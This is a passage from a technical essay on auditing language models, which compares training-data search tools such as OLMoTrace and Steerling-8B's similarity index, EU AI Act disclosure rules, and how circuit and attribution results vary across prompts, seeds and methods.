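The Steerling-8B announcement promises to trace an output to the training data that "drove the output". Madsen and colleagues write more cautiously that the search finds similar text, and that they don't claim to estimate causal influence at the scale of a trillion tokens.

The two-weight model from earlier shows how far apart similarity and influence can be. Its test input was (1, 0):

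| Training example | Input | Cosine similarity to the test input | Change in the output when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | +1.333 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | −0.667 |
| C | (1, 1) | 0.71 | −0.667 |

B and C have the same effect on the output, but a similarity search would return C and miss B. Similarity also doesn't indicate whether an example raises or lowers the output. A is the most similar example, but it lowers the output, while B and C raise it.

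The missing sign would be a serious problem for the bromide answer. A medical page warning against bromide as a salt substitute would closely resemble the answer and could easily rank first, although training on it should make the answer less likely. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier built a benchmark for a related problem, with 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and decoys that stay on topic but leave out the answer. A method that matches only on topic will often pick the wrong document.

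Another weakness of Steerling-8B's search is that the results may not depend much on Steerling-8B itself. A separate embedding model, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, produced the vectors in the index. Guide Labs trained the small converting network to turn Steerling-8B's activations for a chunk into the vector that the embedding model gives the same chunk. If the conversion were perfect, the results would be the same as typing the answer into an ordinary search with that embedding model. Madsen and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that similarity scores should reflect the model's own representation of the text. It would be easy to check how much Steerling-8B's representation affects the results by running both searches and comparing them.

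In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) build the connection to training data into the model. Their models, which have 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters, make each prediction from a small number of learned prototypes, each of which corresponds to a group of related training examples. This links the data to a component of the model instead of to a finished answer. Showing that the examples near a prototype are the ones that shaped it would still require a retraining test.

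Such a test would be practical for Steerling-8B's instruction tuning, which uses a public dataset, Dolci Instruct SFT, and takes far fewer GPU-hours than the roughly 161,000 used for pretraining. Guide Labs could index the dataset, remove the examples most similar to a given answer, repeat the tuning, and compare the resulting model with one tuned after removing the same number of random examples.

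### OLMoTrace: word-for-word matches

OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), finds passages of a model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training data, without examining the model's internal components (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). It works for Ai2's OLMo models, whose training data are public. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, from every stage of training.

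The search has five steps:

1. Find every passage of the answer that occurs in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. A passage can't run past the end of a sentence or start in the middle of a word.
2. Keep the most distinctive passages. OLMoTrace multiplies together the frequencies of a passage's tokens and keeps the passages with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. This favors long passages with rare words.
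3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each passage, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping passages, and merge excerpts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, using the prompt and the answer together as the query.

Checking every passage against trillions of tokens would normally take far too long. OLMoTrace avoids this with an index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows. Suppose the answer contains "sodium bromide to soup", which doesn't occur in the corpus. In the index, it might fall between "sodium bromide tablets" and "sodium bromide was". The longest match is always with one of these two neighbors, and here it is "sodium bromide". OLMoTrace therefore needs only one lookup for each starting position in the answer, and it can run the lookups in parallel.

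The search took an average of 4.46 seconds in a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens. It runs on a machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage, and needs no GPUs. Liu and colleagues considered influence functions, but judged that they required too much computation for trillions of tokens.

In one example, OLMo stated that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data and linked to the original web page. In another, a story in the style of Tolkien contained the sentence "I'm going on an adventure", which also appears in a piece of hobbit fan fiction.

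A match proves that the words were in the training data, which a similarity search can't prove, but not that the model learned them from that document. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it. If many documents contain the same phrase, the ten displayed are a random sample. Some documents are also off topic. When GPT-4o rated the documents' relevance from 0 to 3, the first result averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50.

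OLMoTrace also misses text the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. On passages longer than 15 tokens, its mean reciprocal rank was about 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a competing method's, because each new name breaks a long match into short, common pieces.

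This is a serious gap for an audit, since Grosse and colleagues found that the training text with the most influence on a large model's output often shares the output's subject but not its wording. If a model learned to suggest bromide from a hundred chemistry exercises, OLMoTrace might find none of them. It works well for finding copied text and checking the source of a quotation, but it can only suggest which examples to test by retraining.

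### What an outside auditor needs

Testing every link of a trail takes more than a search tool. The auditor needs the exact prompt and output, which the doctors in the bromide case didn't have, and several things that only the developer can supply:

| Material | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Final weights | Ablation, patching, steering and gradients |
| Training data from every stage | Searching and scoring the documents the model really trained on |
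| Data order, random seeds and training settings | Retraining in which only the chosen documents change |
| Checkpoints from during training | Seeing when a component formed, and restarting just before that point |

Data order and checkpoints are easy to overlook. An auditor who knew which documents were in the data, but not their order, could not reproduce effects that depend on timing, such as those Lee and colleagues found for induction heads. Checkpoints also save a great deal of compute, because the auditor can train two copies from a checkpoint saved shortly before the model learned something, instead of training twice from the beginning. To resume training properly, the auditor also needs the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights.

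The Pythia models come closest to having everything needed for tracing, but those Chen and colleagues retrained are small. The OLMo models are much larger and have public weights and training data, so they are the natural choice for studying behavior such as refusal or misalignment.

Steerling-8B's base weights are public, and Madsen and colleagues list the datasets it trained on, most of them also public, with the number of tokens from each. An outsider could rebuild much of the corpus, though the list doesn't give the order of the documents. The public software lets an independent auditor repeat two of the three kinds of attribution, prompt and concept, without Guide Labs' help. It doesn't include the third, the search of the training data. Guide Labs asks users to contact it for that search and also offers it on Clarity, a platform the company opened by invitation in June 2026.

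Llama, Gemma and Qwen have public weights but undisclosed training data, so researchers have to search a proxy corpus. Outsiders normally have neither the weights nor the data for a closed model such as the one behind ChatGPT.

### What developers have to disclose

In the European Union, Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* sets out this rule. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the summary includes a list of the websites that supplied the most data.

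The requirement took effect on August 2, 2025, and models already on the market must comply by August 2, 2027, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to check compliance and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission will not audit the content of the training data.

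These summaries are too coarse for attribution. For the bromide answer, a summary might show that the developer had collected text from a chemistry site, but not which pages, how many copies of each, or when the model trained on them. Researchers can't compute an influence score from a website's name alone. The summaries are meant instead to help copyright holders and others find out whether a developer used their material.

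The AI Office's powers include requesting technical documents, evaluating models, obtaining access to them and ordering corrective measures, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. But its capacity is limited. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

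With access to a model's weights, those staff could run ablation and patching experiments on a harmful answer. To trace the answer back to training data, they would also need the training documents, their order and the checkpoints. Even an official with the power to demand these could not trace the answer if the developer had not recorded the order or had deleted the checkpoints.

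## Whether each link gives the same answer when repeated

An auditor who had all of these records could still get a different trail on a second attempt. The components that a search finds can change with the choice of prompts, and the scores of training examples can change with the random seed of the training run. A repeatable answer can still be wrong, as in the two-weight model, where restricted influence always gives example B an incorrect score of 0. But if repeating an analysis changes the answer, either at least one of the answers is wrong or there is more than one right answer.

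### How much circuits vary

Many methods for finding circuits score each edge (a connection between two components) by its effect on φ, average the scores over a set of prompts, and keep the edges with the highest averages. Exact scores require separate runs for every edge, so researchers often use edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects from gradients. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much the results vary in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The models had to complete a sentence with the right name, make a verb agree with its subject, or choose a year later than the one in the prompt.

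Even exact scores in GPT-2 small varied widely from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

The researchers then built 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit in each. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. They also tried new prompts of the same kind and paraphrased prompts:

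| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Random redrawing of the same prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

If two circuits have 100 edges each and a Jaccard index of 0.56, they share about 72 edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is above 0.8 when the prompts are redrawn.

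Search settings can matter even more. On the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, changing how the method averaged scores and what it substituted for an activation produced two circuits that shared only 3 of 35 edges. On the name task, two versions of EAP agreed on 1 of 14 edges. But those name circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so they were poor explanations of it, and their low overlap is weak evidence about how much better circuits would overlap.

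*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports an average benchmark score of 2.03 for its method over three seeds, with a standard deviation of only 0.038. This score measures how well the selected components perform, so it could be this stable even if each seed selected different components.

### Several circuits for one behavior

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network small enough to check every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its output perfectly, and they could interpret each one as logic gates in 536 ways on average. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when they trained one network on several logic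 functions at once, up to four. Language models perform many tasks at once, so the problem may be smaller in them than in these toy networks.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit for the name task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each gave the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Over 20 searches, 11 of the 7,382 edges appeared in every circuit.

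They conclude that the task has no unique mechanism, but some of their results suggest that the circuits are less independent than they look. The 11 common edges alone gave the right name more than 90% of the time. Removing the first circuit from the model also reduced accuracy to 46%, about chance, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges were still there. Either the common edges account for much of the second circuit's accuracy, or the rest of the model interferes with its remaining edges. The common edges are not strictly necessary, however. When Chen, Jin and colleagues searched separately for each order of the names in the prompt, they found working circuits without the three most important ones.

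Those three edges also show how ablation can mislead. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. It is unclear why the second cut does so much more damage than the first, since the three edges form a single chain from input to output. Someone testing edges one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. Backup heads can make a component look unimportant in the same way. Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that their circuits differ from backup heads because all of the circuits are already active in normal operation.

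Circuits with different edges may perform the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a copying task in five Pythia models. They extracted 75 circuits, using rare tokens for some and common tokens for others. Edges found for only one range of token frequency improved copying in the other ranges by 81% to 97% as much as in their own, even though the circuits looked specialized. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

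They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorized answer after another. The tests correctly found separate mechanisms. For an audit trail, it therefore makes sense to repeat the search and keep the edges that recur, and to run two circuits on each other's prompts before concluding that they do different things. Some circuits do carry over to different prompts. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), a model reused every head and path of a known circuit for names when the prompts repeated additional names, and only added edges to it.

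### How well scores predict retraining

Researchers usually test training-data attribution with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They retrain the model repeatedly, each time without a random subset of the training data, and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in φ. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.

Retraining on the same data with a different seed also changes φ, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate the two sources of error:

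E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f)

Here f̂ is the predicted value of φ, and f is its value in a retrained model. A better method can reduce the first term but not the second, which comes from the seed. Fixing the seed and the data order removes the second term and changes the question from what training usually produces to what this particular run would have produced.

MAGIC works backward through every training step to compute the exact derivative of φ with respect to each example's weight. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the data, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 on a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. On a fine-tuned Gemma-2B it scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. The comparison favors MAGIC, because the other two aren't designed to reproduce one particular run. MAGIC became less accurate when the researchers removed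 up to 20% of the data, and analyzing each output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for many outputs by computing derivatives for weighted combinations of them.

Ordinary influence functions may describe the effect of slightly adjusting the finished model rather than retraining it. Ilyas and Engstrom cite a 2022 paper by Bae and colleagues, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, for this distinction.

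In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as a random draw from the distribution of models that a dataset could produce. They define an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is removed. Under certain assumptions, including step sizes that shrink during training and weights that settle into a local minimum, they prove that the exact derivative through training approaches the influence function, apart from movement in flat directions. In a regression task, the correlation between the two reached about 0.9 late in training.

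This helps explain why influence functions often fail to predict the effect of removing one example. Suppose φ varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing an example shifts its average by 0.01. A researcher would need about 800 training runs with the example and 800 without it for the shift to be twice its standard error. Comparing averages can also miss an effect. In one small regression, removing one example changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs.

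Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on seeds in *MathaMAGICal*. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic, then tested MAGIC by retraining. Over a full run of the smaller model, 44.7% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the size of the derivatives fixed this, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Over 100 steps of the larger model's training, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99.

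Even the accurate rankings applied to only one run. When Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues scored the same blocks of text with a different seed, batch size or optimizer, the correlation with the original ranking was between −0.01 and 0.09. Patterns by type of text did recur. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks as in the data overall. Deleting all the worked examples from a stretch of training left the model unable to solve any of 200 test problems, compared with 148 solved after deleting random text. (The worked examples had the same format as the test, which may account for part of the effect.)

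A trail that identifies a kind of document is therefore more likely to hold when the model is retrained than one that identifies a single document, which may be true of only one training run. Fine-tuning looks more stable, since Paulo and colleagues' scores for bad advice agreed well between seeds. This may be because their runs all started from the same pretrained model. *dattri* (2024) reports that the LDS varies little over five seeds, but two runs can produce equally accurate rankings with different examples at the top.

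*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) estimates influence from activations instead of weight gradients. For each of up to 1,000 overlapping random subsets of the training data, the researchers train a small operator that reads one layer's activations and shifts the model's output. The operator learns to improve predictions on the subset's text, much as further training on that text would. Applying every operator to a new prompt gives one measurement per subset, and a regression that favors sparse solutions turns these measurements into scores for as many as 11.4 million examples. Dagli and colleagues report that STRIDE had the highest LDS of the methods they compared on pretraining data and ran more than 12 times as fast as the strongest alternatives.

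The regression assumes that only a few examples matter for any one output and that their effects are additive. The first assumption is doubtful for recall, given the evidence that models learn facts from many documents together, and near-duplicates break the second. STRIDE also doesn't find the component that carries an example's effect, because its operators are added to the model.

### Input scores

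Integrated gradients gives the same scores every time for a fixed model, input and baseline, but changing the baseline can reverse the result, and both results are correct for their baselines. In the earlier example of the smaller of two numbers, with the input (1, 3), the first number got all the credit with a baseline of (0, 0). With a baseline of (1, 0), the second number gets all the credit, because the first doesn't change between that baseline and the input.

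Completeness also limits what a researcher can learn from any score. The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² both go from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, so every complete method gives x a score of 1 in both cases. But a small further increase in x raises f and lowers g. A researcher can't tell from the score alone which way the output would move, and has to change the input and rerun the model to find out.

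Retraining adds another source of variation. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that attribution maps for images can differ between training seeds. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) compared the attention weights of models trained with eight seeds. The weights were surprisingly stable on a sentiment dataset but varied fairly arbitrarily between seeds for one class of a diabetes dataset.

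### Why two attributions conflict

Two attributions can conflict because one estimate is wrong, because the model has redundant parts, or because the methods answer different questions. Suppose one method says that component A produces a behavior and another says component B. A researcher can tell the explanations apart in three steps:

1. Repeat both methods with the same φ, prompts and replacement values. If they now agree, they were answering different questions.
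2. If they still disagree, remove A, then B, then both, and measure the fall in φ each time.
3. Repeat the removals with new prompts, and remove random components of the same size as a control.

The numbers below are hypothetical:

| Explanation | Fall in φ without A | Fall in φ without B | Fall in φ without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method that chose B is wrong | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| A and B can replace each other | 1 | 1 | 8 |
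| A acts through B | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In the last case, the methods have found different steps of the same path. The test also works for training data if retraining replaces ablation. In the two-weight model, for example, it would show that the two copies of example A are redundant.

Several conflicts in earlier sections fit one of these explanations. BM25 and TrackStar measure different things, as do Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions. Restricted influence predicts the effects of ordinary retraining incorrectly. The mismatch between the layers that causal tracing finds and those that carry influence remains unexplained.

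### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers often make stronger claims than their evidence allows. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, in which evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. The lowest rung is association, which means that two things occur together. The next is intervention, which means that changing one thing changes the other. The highest is the counterfactual, which concerns what would have happened in one particular case.

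The first three rows below follow their discussion of refusal. The others apply the same ladder to training data.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations | The layer contains information about refusal | The layer causes refusal |
| Changing a direction changes refusal on test prompts | The direction affects refusal on such prompts | It is the only mechanism, or it works against new jailbreaks |
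| A change to the activations restores refusal on one jailbroken prompt | The change would have prevented that failure | The same change works on other prompts |
| A training document resembles the answer | The training data contain similar text | The document influenced the answer |
| Retraining without some documents changes the average φ over many seeds | The documents affect what this kind of training usually produces | They affected this model's answer |
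| Retraining without them changes φ with the original seed and data order | They affected this model's answer | They would matter in another run |

An audit of a single answer needs counterfactual evidence. Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims impossible to verify without controlled supervision. Neural networks make such claims easier to test, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. A developer who has kept the seed, data order and checkpoints can also rerun part of the training with one change. Even then, if an intervention succeeds, a different one might have worked as well.

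### How uncertainty grows along a chain

Suppose a trail links documents to a feature, the feature to an answer, and words in the prompt to the feature. If each of these three links is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole trail is right 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the time. For the whole trail to be right 80% of the time, each link would have to be right about 93% of the time.

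The links' errors may not be independent. If all three links depend on the same mislabeled feature, they will tend to fail together. If each link is right 80% of the time, the whole trail could then be right up to 80% of the time, but only 40% if the errors never coincided.

Estimates of effect size also become less certain when links are combined. Suppose removing the documents is estimated to weaken the feature by 2 units, and each unit of the feature is estimated to add 3 to φ. The predicted fall in φ is then 6. If the two estimates have independent errors, each with a standard error of 25%, the prediction has a standard error of about 35%, or roughly 2.

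Swapping the feature's activation between models trained with and without the documents avoids this multiplication, because it measures the documents' effect through the feature in one experiment. Repeating the swap with several seeds would show whether the result holds across training runs.
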